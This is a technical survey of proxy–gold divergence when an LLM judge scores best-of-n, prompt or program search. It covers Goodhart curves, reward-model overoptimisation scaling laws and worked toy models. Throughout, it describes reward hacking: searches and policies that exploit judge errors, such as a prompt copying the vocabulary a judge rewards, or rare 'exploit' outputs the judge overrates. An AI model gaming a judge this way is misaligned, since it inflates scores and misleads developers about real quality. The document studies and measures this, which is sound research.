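# Measuring proxy–gold divergence when search is scored by an LLM judge

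## What is measured when a search is scored by an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another system's output, either by scoring it or by picking the better of two outputs. Developers use judges because much of what they want from generated text, such as helpfulness or clarity, can't be calculated with a formula, and because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge also makes automated search possible, since a program can try many variants of an answer, a prompt or a piece of code and keep whichever the judge scores highest.

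The judge's score may rise without the work getting any better. Checking for this requires a second, independent measure of quality and a record of how strongly the search has optimized the judge's score.

### The search loop

In each round of the search, a proposer, usually another language model, writes candidates, the system runs them, and the judge scores the results. The search then keeps the highest-scoring candidate and starts the next round from it, often giving the proposer the judge's written criticism too.

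In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) ran this loop on agent programs, the code around a language model that determines which tools it calls, what information it retains and what happens when an attempt fails. In each of 40 rounds, a coding model rewrote the program, every rewrite attempted the same 500 shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, and the judge scored the attempts. A rewrite replaced the current program only if its average judge score was higher. WebShop also computes its own reward for each purchase. Teng and colleagues withheld this reward from the loop, which makes their run usable as a measurement. When they checked the reward afterwards, it had gone up.

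Searches differ in what they change. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for one input and keeps the one with the highest judge score. It does this once per input and carries nothing over to the next. Prompt search revises the instructions that a model receives. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version, in which a language model reads the record of a few attempts at a small batch of tasks and rewrites one prompt. The new prompt joins the pool only if it scores better on the same batch. GEPA works with any numerical metric, including exact answers and unit tests, so it belongs here only when the metric is a judge's score. Program search revises code or a multi-step workflow, as in JET. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allows candidates to be either code or text and uses a judge as the entire fitness function.

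In all of these searches, the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. The judge does too, at least in the cases that are easy to interpret. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes this from cases where people repair the judge while the search is exploiting it, because each repair changes the problem the search is solving. A mistake can also do more harm when the search's result is reused. A bad instruction in an accepted prompt can spoil a whole class of later answers, while a bad pick in best-of-n spoils only one.

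### Proxy, gold, pressure and gap

Wahi's notation covers every kind of search above. Let $\pi$ stand for the whole system in its current state, including its prompt, its code and any rule for picking among samples. It receives a task $x$ and returns an output $y$. If $R(x,y)$ is the quality actually wanted and $\hat{R}(x,y)$ is the judge's score, then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat{J}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x,y)],$$

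where both averages run over tasks and outputs. $\hat{J}$ is the expected proxy score, the quantity that the search maximises. $J$ is the expected gold score, which has to stay outside the loop.

Nobody observes $R$ directly, so studies estimate it with human ratings, a held-out judge that never guided the search, or verified correctness, all of which have their own errors. The judge that guided the search cannot be used to estimate $R$. Two of the four benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used measure final quality by the judge agent's average score. A gain on those two is a gain in $\hat{J}$, and $J$ remains unknown.

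Optimisation pressure is how strongly the search has selected on the proxy score, measured on a stated scale. The simplest scale is the number of candidates tried. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n, the standard formula is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives about 0.64 nats for the best of four. KL works reasonably well for comparing pressure within one method, but it is misleading across methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce similar effects.

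The proxy–gold gap is the difference $g(\pi)=\hat{J}(\pi)-J(\pi)$. It is meaningful only if both scores share a scale, and even then the raw figure can mislead. If a judge scores every output ten points above its gold score, the gap is ten, but the judge still ranks outputs perfectly and searching with it does no harm. Wahi's remedy is to report the change from the unoptimised system, $g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)$, in which the ten points cancel, and to report $J$ and $\hat{J}$ separately. For a similar reason, Gao and colleagues shifted every scorer so that the starting model averaged zero.

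Overoptimisation is the part of a search in which the proxy score rises while the gold score falls. Wahi's criterion is $\Delta\hat{J}>0$ and $\Delta J<0$, where $\Delta$ is the change from one level of pressure to the next.

### Four things that can happen to the gold score

In the invented figures below, the judge's score and the gold score both run from 0 to 100, and the search starts at 50 on each. The judge's score follows the same path in every case, and only the gold score differs.

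| Candidates tried | Judge's score | Gold rises too | Gold levels off | Gold peaks and falls | Gold never moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 58 | 57 | 56 | 56 | 50 |
| 16 | 65 | 64 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 64 | 71 | 70 | 61 | 57 | 50 |
| 256 | 76 | 75 | 61 | 52 | 50 |
| Final gap | | 1 | 15 | 24 | 26 |

In a Goodhart curve, gold rises, peaks and then declines while the proxy keeps rising. Only the column that peaks and falls fits this pattern, but the gap between proxy and gold also widens when gold levels off or never moves. The widest gap in the table, 26 points, comes from a search that did not make the work worse. A growing gap is a reason to think the judge has started to score the search's outputs too high, but only the gold column shows whether the work got worse.

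The number of rows a study fills in also matters. The levelling and falling cases are identical up to 16 candidates, so telling them apart requires a larger search. Someone who measured only the start and end of the falling case would see the gold score rise slightly, from 50 to 52, and miss the peak of 60 in between.

Wahi cites a real case that resembles the flat column, from the production work behind *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026). A revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary that the judge rewarded, while precision at identifying defects did not change. This single before-and-after comparison establishes a gap, but it doesn't show how the scores moved between the two points or what more pressure would have done.

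Some researchers define failure differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a system as reward hacking only when its true reward is lower than that of the base policy (the system before optimisation). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates this as an inequality, which in the notation above is $J(\pi)<J(\pi_0)$. The falling column shows overoptimisation from 16 candidates onward, but no reward hacking by this definition, because it ends at 52. So a study that reports "no reward hacking" in this sense may still have searched well past the best stopping point.

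### Why agreement on ordinary outputs is not enough

The popular wording of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also gives Goodhart's own wording, which is about statistical regularities that collapse when people use them for control. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which restates the law for LLM judges, a system under enough pressure tends to satisfy a learnable scoring signal instead of the real goal if the signal is easier to satisfy.

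A judge that agrees with human raters on a sample of the system's ordinary outputs may still be less accurate on the outputs a search returns. The search returns the outputs with the highest judge scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. The more selective the search is, the more a few overrated outputs can matter.

Wahi gives a toy model with five possible outputs, two of which the judge badly overrates. One occurs 3.5% of the time, with a judge score of 0.92 and a true value of 0.40. The other occurs 0.5% of the time, with a judge score of 1.00 and a true value of 0.10. On the remaining 96% of outputs, the judge is off by at most 0.10. An ordinary validation study would probably pass this judge, because its scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the true values, as calculated from Wahi's figures. Running best-of-n on the same figures gives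 the following results.

| Samples drawn (n) | Average judge score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

With a hundred draws, the true value is lower than with no search. The 1-in-200 output appears in about 39% of such batches and wins whenever it appears. The model demonstrates a mechanism and doesn't show how often real judges make errors like this, but it does show that a correlation of 0.93 cannot rule them out.

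Agreement figures can also overstate how useful a judge is for search, even when the search is very mild. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across the whole set, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Most of the variation was between prompts (74% of it in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels). Some prompts drew worse replies overall, and the judge's scores matched the labels on which prompts those were. That agreement doesn't help with best-of-four selection, which only compares replies to the same prompt. Choosing the reply the judge scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought over a random pick.

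Some of that loss came from coarse scoring, because the judge gave both replies the same score in two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two replies directly, on a separate set of matched pairs, the captured share rose from 21% to 61%. Selecting with this judge wasted much of the search, but the average pick was still better than random. The experiment selects once with a fixed judge, so it doesn't test repeated optimisation, where a Goodhart curve could develop. The reference labels are stored scores from an earlier pipeline, and Landesberg acknowledges that they are themselves proxies for quality.

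Measuring the correlation again after optimisation does not fix the problem either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) examined agents in four simulated environments and found reward hacking even where proxy and true reward had a significant positive correlation. The correlation was lower for the trained agents than for early versions of the same agents, but it was still high. It was negative in only one of the four environments.

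### Exploiting the judge and overfitting the tasks

A search can also fail by overfitting, which is easy to confuse with exploiting the judge because both give the winner a score it doesn't deserve. Suppose a prompt search runs on fifty tasks and ends with a prompt full of hints about those fifty. The same judge will score that prompt well on those tasks and worse on the next fifty. If the search instead ends with a prompt that tells the model to use some phrase the judge overrates, that prompt will score well on the next fifty tasks too. Lambert draws this distinction between overfitting, where results on a single measure of a single task differ between old data and new, and overoptimisation, where the system really has improved on the proxy but the proxy was never quite the right measure.

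The practical upshot is that a held-out test set, the standard protection in machine learning, does only half the job. Wahi separates the two kinds of independence that a study can supply. New inputs with the same judge can expose memorised cases and miss a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere. A second evaluator on the same inputs can expose the shortcut, unless it shares the weakness, but the inputs are no fresher than before. Teng and colleagues supplied both, since they used WebShop's own reward to assess the final programs on the search tasks and then on a separate set. (Plain luck can inflate a winner's score as well, and that part of it disappears when the same judge rescores the winner on fresh items.)

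The Goodhart curve comes from work on reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. Gao and colleagues traced its rise and fall with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, so fixed weights alone don't prevent the fall. But neither method rewrites prompts or programs. A new line in a prompt can shift the model's behaviour on every input, and a new program can change what the model is asked to do. Wahi's analysis doesn't give a general ranking of these methods by risk, because the outcome depends on which of the judge's errors a particular search can reach and whether it finds them. Measurement is therefore needed to establish whether the curve also appears when an LLM judge does the scoring and the search changes only text or code.

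## What did the reward-model experiments find?

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, its score for an answer, in place of text. Developers train one on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have picked the answer they prefer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out the usual recipe. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between two underlying rewards:

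$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights to make the choices people made as likely as possible under the model's scores. Developers then use the reward model in place of people in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they train a second model, the policy, to write answers that score highly.

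*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found this rise and fall in quality with human raters, who judged summaries from policies that had optimised a reward model to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the raters' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. But each point on such a curve requires a new batch of human comparisons, and fitting a formula takes many points with small differences between them.

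### A model in place of the human raters

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by using another model to do the labelling. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on following instructions, and treated its score as true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy (1.2 billion parameters in the main runs) against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

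The gold scores influenced the optimiser only through the labels used to train the proxy. Computing a gold score takes one pass through a model, so the experimenters could measure it at as many levels of optimisation pressure as they liked. For best-of-n, they didn't need a new run at each n, because a standard estimator can use one large pool of samples to estimate the winner's expected gold score at every smaller n.

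*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies use this synthetic-gold design, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to supply scores during training. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy to mimic real human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies reward models retrained over several rounds, pairs a gold model of 7 billion parameters with proxies of 70 million and 160 million.

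### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured pressure as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and expressed gold scores in standard deviations above that policy's average. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score $R$ then followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

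In both formulas, $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ the later decline, and both are fitted separately for each combination of method and proxy. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying candidates on the data rather than deriving them. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably doesn't hold near that point.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which gives

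$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}, \qquad R^*=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

(The paper's caption for the predicted maximum best-of-n scores gives $\alpha/2\beta$, which is the position of the peak, not its height.) A single turning point is also consistent with theory, since Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under stated conditions, the gold score in best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once.

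To convert $d$ into a number of samples, rank all possible answers by proxy score and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be an answer's place in the ranking. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Neither the policy nor the proxy appears in the result, so the experimenter needs to know only n.

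For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d=2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to an $n$ of just under 148. At that point it is one standard deviation above its starting value.

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
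| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples give nine tenths of the possible gain in gold score, and the decline after the peak is slow. Researchers who stopped at 1,000 samples would have to detect a drop of 0.05 to see that the gold score had started to fall. It would not return to its starting level until n reached about 24 million. With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning formula would peak at $d=e^3$, a KL divergence of roughly 400 nats, so coefficients fitted to one method are meaningless in the other's formula.

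Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for best-of-n KL is an upper bound, not an equality. The integral above assumes that no single answer has a noticeable probability, a condition that many papers leave out. If a model has just two outputs, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time. The true divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Long free text at moderate n can meet that condition, but a yes-or-no answer can't.

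The smooth Goodhart curve is also an average over questions, and a single question may not follow it. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, the highest of the three.

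### How far the formulas could predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula extrapolated accurately. This is better evidence than a close fit, since it's easy to find a formula that fits a rise and fall after seeing the data. The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. They fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, but had already seen the rest when they chose the formula.

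Proxy scores were harder to predict than gold scores. They look almost linear in $d$, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly, and extrapolations to higher KL were too low for both methods. The 2022 work therefore gives a tested formula for the gold score but not for the proxy–gold gap.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies did better. With the policy and the data fixed, $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with proxy size, so as $\beta$ falls, the gold score peaks further from the initial policy. The trend has a lower limit, since two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters were barely better than chance, and Gao and colleagues excluded them.

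Training on more comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same data made no difference.

A proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons may not show how much optimisation it can withstand. Gao and colleagues tested a related idea, that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust whatever their size and training data, and found only weak support for it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the synthetic-gold design to judges that give their verdict as text. Policies trained against the judges that agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories usually had a lower peak gold rating, which counts against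 relying on accuracy.

The larger policy did not exploit the proxy any faster than the smaller one, though the experiments compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and its proxy–gold gap was almost the same.

In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, had about the same effect as stopping early. The gold score at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

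### Comparing pressure across methods

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods because each method moves away from the starting policy differently. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows roughly as $\log n$. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the result of the previous one, and KL grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, which increases KL without adding any optimisation.

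The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning still began with a wider gap between the two scores and then reached a higher peak gold score. This plot may be more useful for experiments with LLM judges, because every search records a proxy score, no matter what the search changes.

### The same hump without a separate reward model

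Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, so the reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities. Because there is no separate proxy to exploit, one might hope the decline would disappear.

Rafailov and colleagues also found overoptimisation in direct alignment algorithms, which train on preference data without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold score was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. Under loose constraints, the models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated soonest, while the largest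 showed little or no decline under one of the algorithms, IPO.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the 2022 best-of-n formula, did about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but they don't settle whether the formula needs a logarithm. They also cover only the gold half of a Goodhart curve, and the gold score here is itself an LLM judge's opinion.

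### A different law for the role of data

In the 2022 formulas, the amount of training data acts only through $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, make it explicit. If the proxy trained on $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its start, they propose that the achievable gain in gold score grows as

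$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The best of $m$ independent draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. A budget of $K$ nats lets an optimiser do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ draws, so the gain can't grow faster than $\sqrt{K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about any others. So in the model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, no optimiser can beat the best of those $2M$, which caps the gain at around $\sqrt{\log M}$.

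The test of the part about data used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 of the gold model's comparisons. Each proxy's peak was the highest average gold gain it reached in best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. It therefore looks very unlikely that the peak grows as fast as $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$.

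Plain $\log M$ comes much closer to the fit of $\sqrt{\log M}$, at 99.0%. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that flipped a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%). The tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The two are hard to distinguish by curve fitting because $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole experiment, and over that range it is nearly a straight line in $\log M$.

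The new law matches the 2022 best-of-n formula on the early climb, since $\sqrt{K}$ is $d$. At larger $K$, the 2022 formula peaks and then falls, whereas the 2026 law goes flat once $K$ passes $\log M$, because it describes the most that a given amount of data can achieve and has no term for the harm done by optimising further. Aouad and colleagues accept that this harm is real and recommend letting $K$ grow in step with $\log M$ to avoid it. Both laws could hold if the height of the 2022 peak, $\alpha^2/4\beta$, grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

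On small datasets, Gao and colleagues reported a threshold near 2,000 comparisons, while Aouad and colleagues fitted one smooth curve from 600 upwards. The models and prompts differ too much for either result to refute the other. The $\sqrt{K}$ part of the new law has been tested less. The published fits relate the peak gain to $M$, with n chosen to maximize the gold score, so the dependence on $K$ rests on the proof and on the 2022 results. The proof assumes that gold scores follow a bell curve, but the scores were skewed on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues inspected.

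### What the design takes for granted

In the synthetic-gold experiments, the proxy learns from the gold model's own labels. The experimenters can make it better or worse by changing its size or its data, which is how they obtained trends in $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A developer who writes grading instructions for a commercial chat model has a single judge, often of undisclosed size, and no value of $M$ to put into the 2026 law. The judge's errors may also have a different source. A proxy disagrees with its gold model because it had too little capacity or too few comparisons, whereas a prompted judge may have a consistent bias, such as toward long answers, that no one trained it to match to the people whose preferences count. The judges used by Raychev and colleagues are more similar to a prompted judge because they are language models that write out a verdict, but in the main experiments they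 were also trained on labels from a gold model.

The gold score in these experiments is also exact by definition, and it costs almost nothing to compute. Anyone testing a search against a prompted judge has only an estimate of gold, and a decline of 0.05, like the one between 148 and 1,000 samples in the worked example, could easily be too small to detect with a few hundred ratings. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people really want, and that the results might not carry over to real settings because reward models resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate the same kind of answer, both scores will go up and the result will look like an improvement.

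Distance is the hardest of the three to replace. The best-of-n formula, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, requires $n$ independent draws from one fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, experimenters can compute KL from the policy's probabilities before and after training. In prompt or program search, each proposal usually depends on how earlier ones scored, so one cannot simply use the number of candidates tried as $n$. Even a search that changes a model's weights may not produce a usable KL record. Raychev and colleagues had KL values for their runs, but some were smoothed and others had an incomplete processing history, so they declined to draw a quantitative KL frontier from them.

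## When does the gold score fall, and when does it only level off?

A judge can score every output wrongly and still be safe to optimise against if it ranks them correctly. Wahi points out that a constant error leaves the ranking intact. Compressing all the scores into the range from 7 to 9 does too, provided that this creates no ties.

Random error costs something, but it need not cause a decline. Gao and colleagues analyse a proxy score $\hat{X}=X+Z$, where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ is noise independent of it. If both follow bell curves, the expected gold score of an output with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

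$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat{X}=\hat{x}]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat{x}-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Each extra point of proxy score therefore adds a fixed fraction of a point to the gold score. If the gold scores and the noise have equal variances, that fraction is one half. Suppose gold scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

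| Samples (n) | Proxy score | Gold score | Gold score with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 75.1 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 82.4 |

The gold score keeps rising even though the proxy–gold gap reaches 23 points. At every n, the noisy judge gives about 71% of the improvement a perfect judge would.

This kind of noise can't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. They expect the main cause to be extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, even where extra words no longer help. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they didn't test separately.

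### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

The gold score can fall, for example, when a model has three possible outputs for a task and one is an exploit, a poor output that the judge rates above the other two.

| Output | Probability | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.800 | 50 | 50 |
| Good | 0.199 | 80 | 80 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 95 | 20 |

Best-of-n returns the exploit if it appears at least once in n draws, which has probability $1-0.999^n$. It returns an ordinary output only if all n draws are ordinary, with probability $0.8^n$. Otherwise it returns a good one. The expected gold score is therefore

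$$20+60(0.999)^n-30(0.8)^n.$$

The last column below changes one number, giving the exploit a gold score of 80 instead of 20.

| Samples (n) | Chance of returning the exploit | Proxy score | Gold score | Gold score if the exploit is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 56.0 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 76.9 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 89.5 | 42.1 | 80.0 |

With the original numbers, the gold score peaks at 78.5 when n is 21 and drops below its starting level after about 510 samples. With the changed number, it levels off at 80. The judge overrates the same output in both cases. The gold score falls only when the outputs with the highest proxy scores have lower gold scores than the outputs ranked just below them by proxy score.

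Ordinary validation would probably miss the problem, as in Wahi's five-output model, because a random sample of 200 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no exploits.

### How the distribution of errors shapes the curve

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into a general result. Let $u$ again be an output's place in the judge's ranking, and let $Q(u)$ be the average gold score at that place. The expected gold score of best-of-n is

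$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

They prove that $V$ can turn downward only if $Q$ does, and that $V$ never has more turns than $Q$. They also show that a defect in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking has little effect until $n$ is around $1/\delta$. In the example above, $\delta$ is 0.001, so testing up to $n = 10$ would reveal almost nothing about the defect. For the same reason, a curve still rising at the largest $n$ tested is weak evidence that it would keep rising.

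Whether $Q$ falls depends on whether an extremely high judge score usually comes from an excellent output or from a very large error by the judge. For gold scores with an upper limit, Gui and colleagues derive a different long-run outcome for each kind of additive error.

| Judge's error | Gold score as n grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, independent of quality | Rises towards the best possible value |
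| Laplace distribution (larger errors become rarer at a constant exponential rate), independent of quality | Levels off above its starting average |
| Heavy-tailed (very large errors are rare but not negligible), independent of quality | Can rise first, then returns to its starting average |
| Bell curve, with the widest spread on poor outputs | Can end below its starting average |

In simulations with n up to 512, the gold score fell under the four heaviest-tailed error distributions at all six proxy–gold correlations tested. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller. When the errors were largest on poor outputs, the gold score fell in four of six settings, in one case below the level expected from random selection. The judge's rank accuracy was still 0.83 in one of the settings where the gold score fell.

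Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed error, when independent of quality, can leave the gold score no higher than its starting average, however high the proxy score goes. They checked two open reward models for heavy tails and found that the scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one model's scores on random strings of text were ambiguous. This would be reassuring if errors were independent of quality, but they say that assumption seems to fail in practice.

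They also note that a bounded score, such as the 1 to 10 scale many LLM judges use, prevents the catastrophic case. The gold score can still fall, as it does in the three-output example, where scores are also bounded, because the judge's error depends on which output it scores.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the condition for a fall is simpler. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the judge's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. Accuracy rises and then falls if $\mu_c>\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$. Correct answers win at small n because they score higher on average, and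 wrong answers win at large n because their scores vary more. The two maxima draw level at roughly

$$n^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

This is an approximate crossover point, not the exact n with the best accuracy, and it is very sensitive to the spread. If the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c$ is 1, then $n^*$ is about 7 when $\sigma_w$ is 1.5 and about 3,000 when $\sigma_w$ is 1.25. A modest error in estimating the spread could therefore change the estimated safe number of samples by a factor of hundreds.

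It's less clear how often real scorers have these defects. Gui and colleagues used public sets of 32 answers per prompt to examine 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures among the top-ranked answers were rare, and all were in code generation, but 32 answers are too few to reveal a defect in the top 0.1%. They also had four reward models score 256 answers to each of a set of maths problems. When the reward model was given both question and answer, no curve showed a statistically supported decline. The clear failure came when one model, Tulu, was given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. These scorers were all reward models, so the results don't show how common such defects are in prompted judges.

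### Four regimes for selection among samples

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the gold score can respond as selection gets stronger. To tell which one applies, they plot the gold score against the proxy ranking and look at the slope at each end.

| Regime | Slope among the lowest proxy scores | Slope among the highest proxy scores | Path of the gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Upward or flat | Upward or flat | Rises throughout |
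| Hacking | Upward | Downward | Rises, then falls |
| Immediate decline | Downward or flat | Downward or flat | Falls from the start |
| Decline then improvement | Downward | Upward | Falls, then rises |

The slope at the top is a good guide to large n. The slope at the bottom is a poor guide to small n, and Khalaf and colleagues' own toy example is an exception to their rule. In it, gold is proportional to $x^{12}(1-x)$, where $x$ is the proxy ranking from 0 to 1. This curve is flat at the bottom and slopes down at the top, so the table predicts immediate decline. But the expected gold score of best-of-n is proportional to

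$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)},$$

which rises until n is 12 or 13 and returns to its starting value only at n = 156. Scaled so that the best single output is worth 1, gold starts at 0.19, peaks at 0.68 and is down to 0.03 by n = 1,000.

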